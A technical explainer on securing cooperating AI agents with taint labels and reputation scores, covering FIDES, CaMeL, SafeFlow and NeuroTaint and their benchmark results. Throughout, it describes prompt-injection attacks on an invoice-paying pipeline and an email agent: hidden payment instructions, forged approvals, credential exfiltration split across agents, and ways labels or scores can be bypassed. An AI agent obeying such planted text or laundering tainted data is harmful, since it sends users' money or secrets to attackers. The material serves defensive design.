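# Combining agent reputation with taint labels to control what flows between cooperating AI agents

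## Taint labels, reputation scores and how they can work together

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions, such as searching the web, reading a file or sending a payment, and ordinary software carries them out. Developers also build teams of agents, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Two kinds of safeguard help determine how far the receiving agent should rely on that input. A taint label is a tag on a piece of data that records how far the data's sources can be trusted (integrity) or who may see the data (confidentiality). The label stays with the data as agents copy and combine it. A reputation score is a numerical estimate of how an agent will behave, based on its past behavior. Taint labels come from computer security research of the 1970s, and reputation scores come from the online marketplaces and file-sharing networks of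 around 2000. Most systems for AI agents use one or the other.

### A pipeline that pays invoices

A small company might use three agents to pay its suppliers. The search agent looks up suppliers on the web and downloads their invoices. The summarising agent reduces each invoice to a few lines stating who is owed money, how much, and into which account. The payment agent, which is the only one with access to the bank, reads those lines and makes the transfer.

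Now suppose an attacker adds a sentence to an invoice, in white type on a white page, ordering that all outstanding sums be paid into a new account today. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces the weakness to LLMs receiving instructions and data through the same channel, natural language. It calls the attack direct when the instructions are in the user's prompt and indirect when they are in an email, webpage or file that the agent reads later, as with the invoice. The search agent copies the page, the summariser drops the odd phrasing but keeps the account number, and the payment agent receives a clean line of text from another agent in the same company.

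The attacker can also leave out the instruction. Girrens and Wang point out that an invoice listing the attacker's account gets the payment sent there while every agent performs exactly the steps the user asked for. A filter that looks for suspicious commands would find nothing to remove.

Security researchers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a component with few privileges gets a more privileged one to misuse its authority. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, measured it in a pipeline of four agents (supervisor, researcher, validator, executor) on 60 tasks. They replaced the validator with a routine that forged approvals. When the executor accepted approvals without checking them, every unsafe task went through. When it also checked each request for a signed token and against a separate policy, none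 did, even though the validator was still compromised. The 100% figure is partly a result of the design, since the routine approved everything. It shows what an executor lets through when it relies on approvals alone, but is little evidence of how often attackers would manage to forge them. When a forged approval was instead planted in a retrieved document, the validator approved none of the unsafe tasks but also rejected roughly half of the legitimate ones.

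In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect the problem to grow as the chain of agents gets longer, because each agent that passes on anything that doesn't break a hard rule becomes an "unthinking router".

Secrets can leak along the same route in reverse. For example, the summariser might read an internal file with the highest price the company would pay, then ask the search agent for offers near that figure. The search agent puts the figure into a web query, and whoever runs the website can read it there, even though no single step looks like a leak.

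### Denning's lattice

In 1976 Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, put the tracking of such flows on a mathematical footing. The access controls of the time governed who could open a file and mostly ignored where the contents went afterwards. Her model gives every piece of data a security class (here, a label) and defines an order on the classes. A ⊑ B means that information with label A may flow to a place with label B. An operator then gives the label of anything computed from two inputs. Under mild assumptions, Denning showed, the labels form a lattice: a set with an order in which any two labels have a least upper bound, their join, written A ⊔ B. Two properties define it:

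A ⊑ A ⊔ B and B ⊑ A ⊔ B

if A ⊑ C and B ⊑ C, then A ⊔ B ⊑ C

The first property ensures that a result is at least as restricted as each of its inputs, and the second ensures that it is no more restricted than necessary. Denning argues that without the first, a system might let a program store a + b somewhere while forbidding it to store a there, and the program could then get around the ban by setting b to zero.

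The order is also transitive, and she used this to show that a sequence of operations is secure whenever each operation is secure by itself. This is the useful result for the invoice pipeline, because a check at every handover covers the whole chain.

Data enters the system at a source and is checked at a sink, the action or outlet where it could do harm. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agent permissions, gives the example of a private report as the source and a mail endpoint as the sink. Someone has to assign the first label, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats this as a human job, whether a person does it directly or configures a proxy to do it. The label reflects only what that person knew. In *Agenra*, the trust flag records that somebody declared the origin trustworthy. It does not prove the content correct, since an honest supplier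 can still send a wrong invoice.

The smallest useful lattices have two labels each. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted ⊑ untrusted for integrity and public ⊑ secret for confidentiality, so a higher integrity label means less trust. Some designs, including *PerMIT* (2026), a scheme for protecting agents' long-term memory, reverse the order and combine labels by the greatest lower bound. Either way, one untrusted input makes the combined result untrusted. Confidentiality labels can also list the permitted readers. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document, and Bo, Cy and Di another, then only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both.

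A system that cares about both properties uses the product of the two lattices. Each label is then a pair, and the join works on each half separately:

(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)

An invoice from the open web has the label (untrusted, public), and the file with the price ceiling has the label (trusted, secret). Neither label ranks above the other. A summary that draws on both documents gets the highest label in the lattice, (untrusted, secret). The payment sink should refuse the summary because untrusted text helped shape it, and the web-search sink should refuse it because it may contain the price ceiling. Costa and colleagues state the general policies that a consequential action must depend only on trusted inputs and that data may leave only through a channel whose readers all have permission to see it.

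Nobody can yet trace a single value through a language model's computation. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking agents at the system boundary, lists this as an open problem. The safe assumption is that everything an agent has read influenced everything it writes, so the join for each output has to cover the labels on all of that material. This leads to label creep, in which restrictive labels spread until they block much useful work. In Girrens and Wang's tests, label checks cut the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%.

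The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove also has a gap, because it covers only explicit flows. Denning distinguished these, in which a program copies or computes with a value, from implicit flows, in which a value only affects what happens next. For example, if the payment agent delays a transfer whenever the company's secret cash balance is low, the supplier learns something about the balance even though no agent sent it. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing implicit flows would come close to banning any publicly visible action after an agent has read a secret.

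If labels could only become stricter, the company would never pay an invoice it had found on the web. Two deliberate exceptions, declassification and endorsement, loosen them. Zdancewic, Zheng and colleagues built both into a programming language in *Untrusted Hosts and Confidentiality* (2001). Declassification lets more readers see confidential data and requires the authority of the data's owner. Endorsement raises the data's trust label based on evidence from outside the program, such as a verified signature. Both change only the label, not the data, so a careless endorsement makes data look more trusted than its origin warrants.

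In the example, a bookkeeper endorses the account whether they confirm it by ringing the supplier on a known number or click "approve" without looking. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that users accept roughly 93% of the permission prompts in its coding agent Claude Code, and pay less attention as they see more prompts.

### Reputation as an estimate

A reputation score starts from conduct and ignores where the data came from. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, gave the version that many later designs build on. Before any evidence, treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule turns this into a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and the score is its mean:

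R = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

Seven successes and one failure give 8/10, or 0.8. An agent with no record gets 0.5. Three successes without a failure also give 0.8, as do 79 successes with 19 failures, so the score alone doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, therefore report a confidence value next to the score in Cairn, their rating service for agents and tools, so that users can tell an unrated agent from a mediocre one. Cairn also halves the weight of old evidence every three days. Jøsang and Ismail had already proposed reducing the weight of old ratings for agents whose behavior changes, but in their version a rating loses weight with each new rating rather than with time.

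When scores rest on other parties' ratings, a system has to decide whose ratings count. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for file-sharing networks that weights each rating by the rater's own score. The scores t solve the eigenvector problem t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where C holds the normalised ratings and p spreads a fixed share a of the trust over a few participants whom the operator trusts in advance. In simulations, EigenTrust cut bad downloads sharply even when up to 70% of participants colluded, whereas Cairn's plain pooling broke down once dishonest raters came near a majority. The simulations differ too much for a strict comparison, but the participants trusted in advance probably account for much of the gap, and the method depends on none of them colluding. EigenTrust scores are also relative,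 so two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre, which makes the scores hard to use in any rule with a fixed threshold.

One score per agent can mislead even when every rating is honest. Suppose the summariser has 90 successes and no failures at summarising, and 2 successes and 6 failures at checking bank details. Its pooled score is 93/100, but its score for checking bank details alone is 3/10. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) likewise notes that the reliability of LLM agents depends heavily on context. Contextual reputation addresses this by keeping a separate score R(i | k) for agent i at skill k, though each score then rests on fewer ratings.

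### Three ways to join a score and a label

A reputation score can set the label of what an agent originates. If the summariser adds its own remark that the amount looks normal for this supplier, a high score would give the remark a better label than a low score would. But it is hard to tell what an agent originated, because an agent that has just read a poisoned page can present the attacker's account number as its own finding. *Kairos* avoids this problem by never letting anything an agent emits enter the set of trusted values. A less strict rule would let the score set the label only when the agent has read nothing with a worse label, but the system would then still have to join the labels of the inputs.

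A reputation score can also cap the trust label on an agent's output, so that text from an unreliable agent never counts as fully trusted, even if its inputs were untainted. Fixed caps like this are not new. Zdancewic and colleagues had each party declare in advance which host computers it trusted, and *Agenra* gives each agent a declared limit on how sensitive its data may be. A reputation score would let the cap on trust change with the agent's record.

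A designer can also use the score to decide which agents may endorse. In *PerMIT*, combination never raises trust; only a user's confirmation or a community's endorsement does. For example, a designer could accept endorsements only from agents whose score for checking invoices exceeds 0.95. This would let blocked work resume, but every error in the score would become an error in the labels. If the score were used as a cap instead, a wrong score would only fail to add a restriction.

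Earlier work used behaviour-based scores to control information flow and protect confidentiality. *Trust Management for Secure Information Flows* (Srivatsa, Balfe and colleagues, 2008) defines a partner organisation's score as one minus the fraction of shared items it has leaked. The partner buys a decryption key for the score it claims, and keys for higher scores cost less. The sender encrypts each message to its own estimate of the partner's score. A key for a score above that estimate cannot open the message, so a partner that overstates its score pays less but cannot read what it receives. The scheme depends on the sender's ability to detect leaks, for example with watermarks or decoys, and allows for some error in the sender's estimate.

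*SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes the closest published protocol for AI agents, which assigns a level to every participant and every piece of information.

### The cap worked through

The cap is the easiest of the three to write down. What follows is an illustration and not a published system:

label(output) = join of the input labels ⊔ cap(R(i | k))

Suppose there are three levels of integrity: 0 for trusted, 1 for partly trusted and 2 for untrusted. Denning noted that any such linear order is a lattice, and its join is the larger number. We arbitrarily set the cap at 0 for scores of at least 0.9, 1 for scores from 0.6 to just under 0.9, and 2 for lower scores. Because higher numbers mean less trust, a cap on trust is the lowest number a label can have. The payment sink accepts only level 0, and a second sink, which drafts a payment for the bookkeeper to review, accepts levels 0 and 1.

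The search agent has 47 successes and 1 failure at its task, which gives it a score of 0.96. The summariser has 97 successes and 1 failure, for a score of 0.98, and the payment agent has 18 successes and no failures, for a score of 0.95. All three caps are 0. In the last two rows of the table, the company has replaced its summariser.

| Case | Label of the invoice | After the search agent | After the summariser | Payment request | Outcome |
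|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice from the open web | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Refused |
| Invoice from a supplier portal the company declared trusted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paid |
| Same portal, summariser with 7 successes and 1 failure (0.8) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Draft for the bookkeeper |
| Same portal, summariser with no record (0.5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refused |

In the top row, three agents with excellent records handle the invoice and its label does not change. No choice of scores or thresholds could lower it, because by the first property of the join, an output label is never below any of its input labels, whatever the cap adds. This applies at each handover, so the payment request's label is at or above the web page's label, however long the chain. A good score can therefore never remove taint from data under this rule. An attacker who inflates an agent's score, for example through a Sybil attack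 (one party posing as many raters), can only remove the cap, which leaves the plain label rule in force.

Only an endorsement, which happens outside the formula, can lower the 2. If the company also let reputation decide who endorses, a good score could let an agent clean data by endorsing it.

The cap makes a difference in the portal cases with a new summariser. The inputs are clean, so labels alone would have let both payments through. But Costa and colleagues note that LLMs misread the user's intentions or make needless tool calls even when all their data are trustworthy. Taint labels don't track these errors, though a record of an agent's past mistakes might show that it is prone to them.

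The cap puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A summariser with no record gets the same cap as a proven failure, because the score alone does not distinguish between them. Worse, an agent whose work the system always refuses gets few chances to build a record. Chard and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation. When agents picked their partners at random, Cairn identified persistent liars perfectly, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 1.00. When a hard filter let agents call only partners above a threshold, F1 fell to 0.07 because nobody was gathering evidence on the rest. A company that used the cap would probably need supervised trial tasks to keep gathering evidence for its scores.

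The cap does not affect the confidentiality half of the label, which still rises by the join. A query that draws on the secret price ceiling therefore stays secret no matter how well the search agent has performed.

Labels and scores also offer different kinds of assurance. Designers intend a label rule to hold for every input, including future inputs from an attacker who knows the rule. It does so provided that the initial labels are correct, agents cannot remove them, and no path bypasses the sink. A score of 0.98 estimates how often an agent succeeds at tasks like those it has already done. The Beta formula assumes that every task has the same chance of success, but an attacker can choose a task at which the agent is more likely to fail. For example, 97 good summaries of small, ordinary invoices are weak evidence that the agent will correctly summarize a large invoice crafted to deceive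 it.

A trader can build up a good reputation and then exploit it. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. In Cairn's simulations, some agents also answered correctly for a while and then switched to wrong answers. The scorer detected 95% of them within the simulated period, but only after they had given wrong answers, and in the invoice pipeline the first wrong answer may be the transfer itself. The cap can also take effect too late. If the summariser sends out a summary on Monday with a score of 0.98 and its score collapses on Tuesday, the summary keeps Monday's label unless the system has recorded which agents handled the text and recalculates the label.

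## FIDES: trust labels on data inside one agent

Labels have to work inside a single agent before they can work between several, such as the three in the invoice pipeline. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues at Microsoft described in May 2025, applies labels within one agent by putting ordinary software between the language model and its tools. When the model proposes an action, the software checks labels to determine whether the action may run.

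### The loop and the check

A component called the planner runs the agent in a loop. It takes the latest message and either sends the conversation so far to the model, runs a tool the model has requested, or ends the task with a reply to the user. After a tool runs, its result joins the conversation and the loop starts again. The model only writes requests, which the surrounding program can decline to carry out.

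FIDES attaches a label to every message, request, argument and result. The system prompt and the user's request start as trusted and public. A tool's result takes the label of its source, and its fields can have different labels, so an email can have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body. The model's output gets the join of all the labels in the conversation.

Before each tool call, the program compares the labels with that tool's policy. The two general policies of Costa and colleagues become exact conditions on these labels. A consequential action, such as a payment, requires:

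integrity of (ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ) = trusted

Here ℓ is the label on the request to use the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. A tool that sends data out requires:

recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the data

The second policy doesn't stop prompt injection. An attacker could still choose what the agent sends, but only to people who were already allowed to see it. Used alone, the first policy lets the agent send a secret whenever the decision to send it came from trusted text, on the assumption that the user intended it. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

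In this simple form, label creep happens quickly. Once one email enters the conversation, everything the model writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, even a request that the user spelled out at the start.

### Hiding text behind variables

FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. When a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, the planner stores it in memory and shows the model only a variable name, so the conversation keeps its label. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the planner substitutes the text just before the call. The request and its arguments can then have different labels. For example, a policy could require a trusted recipient for a message but allow the body to come from the web.

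Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. The main model can inspect the variable, which brings the text and its label into the conversation. Or it can send a question to a second, isolated model, which reads the text but has no tools. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this second arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. If the text contains an order to send money, the worst the isolated model can do is write a wrong answer. That answer goes into another variable, which is still untrusted.

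FIDES can also force the isolated model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Costa and colleagues add this form to the label and order the forms by how much information they can hold: yes/no ⊑ list of options ⊑ free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes or no but refuse untrusted free text, because an attacker can control only one bit through a yes or no.

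### One email task, step by step

In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, a user asks the agent to read the three latest emails and, if any of them requests a meeting, create the calendar event. Suppose one of the emails also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an attacker.

| Step | What happens | Integrity of the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user makes the request | Trusted |
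| 2 | The model requests the emails, and the policy allows it | Trusted |
| 3 | The planner stores the emails in variable A and shows the model only the name | Trusted |
| 4 | The isolated model reads A and answers yes or no: does anyone want a meeting? The planner stores the answer in B | Trusted |
| 5 | The main model inspects B and sees "yes" | Untrusted, but only by one yes or no |
| 6 | The isolated model extracts the date, time and participants from A into C | As in step 5 |
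| 7 | The main model requests a calendar event with the contents of C | As in step 5 |

A strict policy blocks step 7 because untrusted data led to the request. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy that allows it, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an injection. Under both policies, the instruction to forward the mailbox never reaches a model that has tools.

The attacker still has some influence. The isolated model might answer yes when nobody asked for a meeting, and the date and guest list come from emails that the attacker may have written. If the calendar sends invitations to everyone on that list, it can also leak data, so the second policy has to cover it.

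CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, closely resembles FIDES and also uses an isolated model. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL as separating control flow (which steps run) from data flow (what passes through them). According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what tools return along the way, whereas a FIDES agent may inspect a variable and accept the restrictions that follow.

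### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. They paired every task with every attack in the same setting and used injected text that names the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. A defence called Tool Filter, in which the model discards unneeded tools at the start, let through 20. With policy checks on, no attacks succeeded against any label-tracking agent.

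That zero comes from a manual review. AgentDojo's scorer counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on. Costa and colleagues excluded three kinds of case across the agents they tested: the scorer had counted a call that the policy blocked, the policy permitted the action, or the injection only changed the wording of an answer. In one attack of the last kind, the agent tells the user to visit a particular place because it is "incredibly gorgeous". Excluding this attack is fair because FIDES's guarantees don't cover it, but the user still sees the attacker's advertisement.

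Two choices in the set-up matter more. First, the researchers labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo targets it, which guaranteed that the labels were right. Developers of real deployments don't have a list of the fields that attackers will target.

Second, the payment policy in the FIDES tests checked the decision to pay but ignored the labels on the arguments. The invoice from the earlier example, which lists the attacker's account but contains no hidden command, would get past it. The planner would hide the invoice in a variable, the isolated model would extract the account number, and the payment would pass because the request itself came from the user. The full version of the first policy would block this payment, but it would also block payment of every legitimate invoice from the same source.

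The next table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no protection | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| GPT-4o, labels and checks only | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o, FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| o1, no protection | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| o1, labels and checks only | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 |
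| o1, FIDES with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed 50% of tasks with GPT-4o and 61% with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. Hiding text behind variables raised these rates by 8 and 16 points over labels and checks alone, but they are still far below the 84% that the unprotected agent completed with either model. Both models are old by now, and the smaller loss with o1 suggests that newer ones would lose less.

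Some of the loss is intentional. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. In other cases GPT-4o confused variable names or fetched data it didn't need. Hiding data can also make decisions worse. In one task the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged by the amount and never looked at the hidden subject line, so the conversation stayed trusted and the change went through. The tested version also left out fixed-form answers, which Costa and colleagues considered unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks, so these figures don't show how well step 5 of the email example works.

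### Fewer approvals, and a release

Kolluri and colleagues argue that an unprotected agent's completion rate is an unrealistic baseline, because real products ask a person to approve consequential actions. They propose counting approvals instead. On AgentDojo with o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without human help. Labels and checks raised this to 35.5%, FIDES to 50.1%, and their own planner, Prudentia, to 59.1%.

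Prudentia runs on top of FIDES and leaves the enforcement unchanged. It tells the model each tool's policy and the conversation's label, and it requires the model to justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse the variable's contents. Suppose a harmless email lists ten jobs, each needing a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, the user has to approve ten actions, but if the user endorses the email first, that one approval is enough. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the benchmark and completed 73.2% of tasks, while FIDES needed 36.8 approvals and completed 75.7%.

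These counts assume that users approve legitimate requests, and the claim that no attack succeeds assumes that they refuse malicious ones. The second assumption matters more with endorsement, because a user who endorses a poisoned email removes the taint from everything the agent does with it. The habits of Claude Code users suggest that many would endorse it.

FLOWSH, by Kim and colleagues, extends the approach to shell commands. The text of a command doesn't reliably show which files it will touch, so FLOWSH runs the command in a sandbox, tracks what it reads, and holds back its file changes until the policy check. On 17 office-style tasks, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it cannot guarantee safety, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work,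 it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and its completion rate was 9.7 points lower.

Microsoft (2026) released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The documentation describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports. A public report contains an instruction to read a file of passwords and post it as a comment. FIDES lets the agent read the file but then labels the conversation private. The comment tool accepts only public content, so FIDES either blocks the call or asks the user, depending on the settings.

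If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, it defaults to untrusted and public. Microsoft describes this as failing closed, which is true for integrity but not for confidentiality. A secret from an unlabelled tool would count as public, so the comment tool could post it. Microsoft also lists label creep as a current limitation, because one untrusted item taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it.

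### How labels pass through a language model

In an ordinary program, the line c = a + b makes c depend only on a and b. A language model instead computes each new token (a word or part of one) from all the tokens before it. *GIF* (2026) points out that any token may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that requires zero influence is either too strict or needs too much computation. It proposes measuring how much information about an input is visible in the output, and intervening only when the amount is large. For now, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), developers can only assume that the output carries the join of all input labels.

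FIDES makes that assumption. The rule requires no knowledge of how the model works, and an attacker can't defeat it with clever wording. But applying it to a whole conversation lowers task completion, as the second row for each model in the completion table shows. On Slack, GPT-4o's completion rate fell from 93.3% to 20.0%. Variables reduce the amount of text the rule applies to without changing the rule.

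The guarantee does not cover implicit flows. Girrens and Wang also cover these, by checking a written plan and giving every step inside a branch or loop the label of the condition that led to it.

A more permissive answer is to keep only the labels of inputs that mattered. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this in three steps. They run the model on the prompt x and all the documents C, which gives an answer y. Then they try less restrictive labels. For each candidate label L, they keep only the documents at or below L, written C|L, and test whether y remains almost as likely:

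U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C|L) ≤ λ

U is the negative of perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, and λ is the acceptable loss. If a label passes, the model runs again on the smaller set of documents, and the new answer is returned with label L.

For example, suppose a trusted page gives New York's population as 8.4 million and an untrusted page gives it as around 8 million. The system doesn't need the untrusted page to answer, so it can use only the trusted page and label the answer trusted.

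The guarantee comes entirely from the second run, because the model that wrote the final answer never saw anything above L. This holds even if the test misjudges which documents mattered or an attacker manipulates it. An attacker can still add distracting material so that no better label passes the test, which reduces usefulness without breaking security.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested this on the 7 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2. They wrote 40 agent conversations, 20 of which allowed a better label. The method found it in 17 cases with the small model and 19 with the large one. It did less well on questions about pairs of news articles, finding the better label in 57% of 647 possible cases with the small model and 39% with the large one. In about 23% of the cases where the method relaxed the label with the small model, it had dropped a source that the correct answer needed,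 so the second answer could be worse than the first. The method also needs extra model calls, though only a few when there are two labels.

It wouldn't help the company pay its invoice. The account number appears only in the untrusted document, so an answer produced without that document can't contain it.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool that infers influence from meaning and causes by examining an agent's log after the run. For each sensitive action, it collects the sources that could have led there, including text the agent stored in memory during an earlier session. It then checks the action's arguments for traces of each source, looking first for a unique marker it had planted in the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similar meaning to any short passage of the source. If it finds none, it asks a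 language model whether the agent would still have taken the action had the source contained something neutral. This last test is for sources that change what the agent does without leaving any of their words in the arguments.

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content influences the action in half of the scenarios. With GPT-4.1-mini running the agents, NeuroTaint missed 13 of these 200 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200. A baseline that they call FIDES, which flags known paths from source tools to sink tools, missed 92 and raised 106 false alarms. Unlike Costa and colleagues' FIDES, this baseline doesn't enforce policies during the run, so the comparison doesn't measure how many attacks the original system would let through.

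NeuroTaint is more precise than a plain join, but it gives up the guarantee. It can distinguish an agent that read a web page and wrote an unrelated report from one that copied the page's contents into the report, while a plain join treats both alike. Ten of its 13 misses involved content that the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory later, and an attacker could deliberately cause either. The judging model also reads the attacker's text, so it could be attacked too. Because the audit happens after the run, it would find the fraudulent transfer only after the money had gone. NeuroTaint seems better suited to gathering evidence about which agents pass on attackers' content, which is the kind of evidence a reputation score needs.

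### Who sets the first label

Both FIDES and the permissive method start from labels supplied by somebody else. Siddiqui and colleagues assume that the labels are correct, and Costa and colleagues assume that they come with the data or that the system can infer them. In practice, developers label data using simple rules about where it came from. Microsoft's account of its prototypes, *Information-flow control*, describes how GitHub's server for AI agents labels content from public repositories untrusted and content from private ones trusted. The label doesn't depend on who wrote the file, so a careless or compromised colleague's work in a private repository starts out trusted.

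Coarse labels also interfere with harmless tasks. In one AgentDojo task, the user wanted a password reset link from their mailbox, and FIDES failed to return the right one because it couldn't distinguish trusted senders from untrusted ones. Mail servers can verify a sender's address, but a sender with a verified address may still be unreliable.

A reputation score might fill this gap. A supplier with years of correct invoices, for example, could start with a better label than a stranger. Costa and colleagues consider a similar step, marking a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector has passed it, and warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. A score would carry the same risk, because FIDES would still enforce the label exactly, but the label would rest on an estimate. An attacker who took over a well-rated supplier's mailbox would also get the supplier's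 rating.

Reputation scores could also help with a threat that FIDES leaves out. FIDES assumes that tools are honest, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. A record of how each tool has behaved would give developers at least some basis for that assumption.

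## Labels across a team of agents: SafeFlow and the cost of label creep

FIDES checks each action against the labels on what a single agent has read. With a team of agents, someone can divide a harmful job so that no agent's share of it looks wrong. For example, if one agent reads a configuration file, a second tidies up the text, and a third sends an email, together they can send a password to a stranger. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the SAFEFLOW protocol, presents a defence for this case. It keeps labels on the whole job as agents hand it around. It lets harmless-looking steps run, and decides whether to allow an action only when an agent is about to do something that can't be undone.

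The attacker in their threat model can write requests and plant text in documents that the agents retrieve, but can't alter the models, the source code or the computers they run on.

### Seven labels on a graph of tasks

The labels in FIDES indicate how far to trust data or who may see it. SafeFlow instead labels steps with kinds of risk, and one step can have several labels.

| Label | Role | What it marks |
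|---|---|---|
| SENSITIVE_READ | Protected source | Reading private data |
| CREDENTIAL_ACCESS | Protected source | Reading passwords, keys or tokens |
| EXTERNAL_SEND | Sink | Emailing, uploading or posting |
| PRIVILEGED_EXEC | Sink | Running a command with special rights |
| CODE_EXEC | Sink | Running code |
| DESTRUCTIVE_WRITE | Sink | Deleting or overwriting data |
| PROMPT_OVERRIDE | Control | Input to the parts that plan and route the work |

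SafeFlow combines sets of labels by taking their union. This is a join in Denning's sense, since sets ordered by inclusion form a lattice. Four of the seven labels describe what a step does rather than what it has read, so the labels on a path can show both where data came from and where it is about to go.

SafeFlow records each job as a graph. The nodes are tasks, messages, tool calls and agent states, and the edges show which step led to which. When an agent delegates a task, sends a message, or rewrites or summarises text, SafeFlow copies the labels along the edge. Retrieving an object adds that object's labels. Calling a tool adds a label for what the tool can do. A trusted wrapper determines this by sorting every tool into one of five classes: retrieve, write, send, execute or control.

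SafeFlow lets agents prepare external sends, privileged commands and destructive writes, but always holds these actions back until it has checked the whole graph. The check blocks an action if a protected source leads to an external send, or if untrusted content has reached the planner, the router or the rules for using tools. It also blocks privileged commands and destructive writes that the task doesn't need or whose target nobody has authorised. SafeFlow requires the same evidence of need and authorisation before it releases anything else it holds back.

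The default labels would not help the company that pays invoices much, because none of them covers payments. Dai and colleagues also describe a set of 14 labels that includes a rule for transfers, which requires an authorised account and amount. Somebody still has to supply the list of authorised accounts. The secret price ceiling could also leak through a search query, because the wrapper classes browsing as retrieval and might not count the query as sending anything.

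### Tracing a stolen credential

Dai and colleagues work through the request "Read the ssh config, extract the token, and email it to me." SSH is a protocol for logging in to remote computers, and the token is a credential stored in its configuration file.

SafeFlow first gives the request three labels based on its wording alone: SENSITIVE_READ, CREDENTIAL_ACCESS and EXTERNAL_SEND. The planner then divides the job into retrieval, rewriting and sending. Agent A reads the file and passes the relevant part to agent B. Agent B rewrites it and passes text containing the token to agent C, which prepares an email. SafeFlow copies the labels at each handover, and the email tool adds EXTERNAL_SEND to the last node.

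The final check now finds a path from a credential to an external send. It discards the email because the path matches a forbidden pattern and nothing in the job authorises sending a credential outside. SafeFlow also reports the path, so a person can see which steps led to the block.

This example is easier than the problem it illustrates, because all three risks appear in the user's one sentence. A filter that read only the request could have caught them. The labels would matter more if agent B had disguised the token, for example by encoding it. A filter on outgoing email might then miss it, but the message would still have the labels of the file the token came from.

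Legitimate emails can be stopped in the same way. Dai and colleagues describe a false positive in which the system detects a credential and an outgoing email but has no record that the recipient is authorised.

### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A language model does three parts of this work. It helps label the original request, alongside a pattern matcher and rules based on the tools involved. It plans the subtasks. For each node, it also reads the nearby messages and tool records and fills in a form with a summary, the active labels, quoted evidence and possible sinks, a step Dai and colleagues call context reconstruction.

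The rest is ordinary code, which copies labels along edges, decides which actions to hold back, merges the records and applies the final rules. The same records always give the same verdict, but two runs of the same request can get different verdicts if the model fills in the forms differently.

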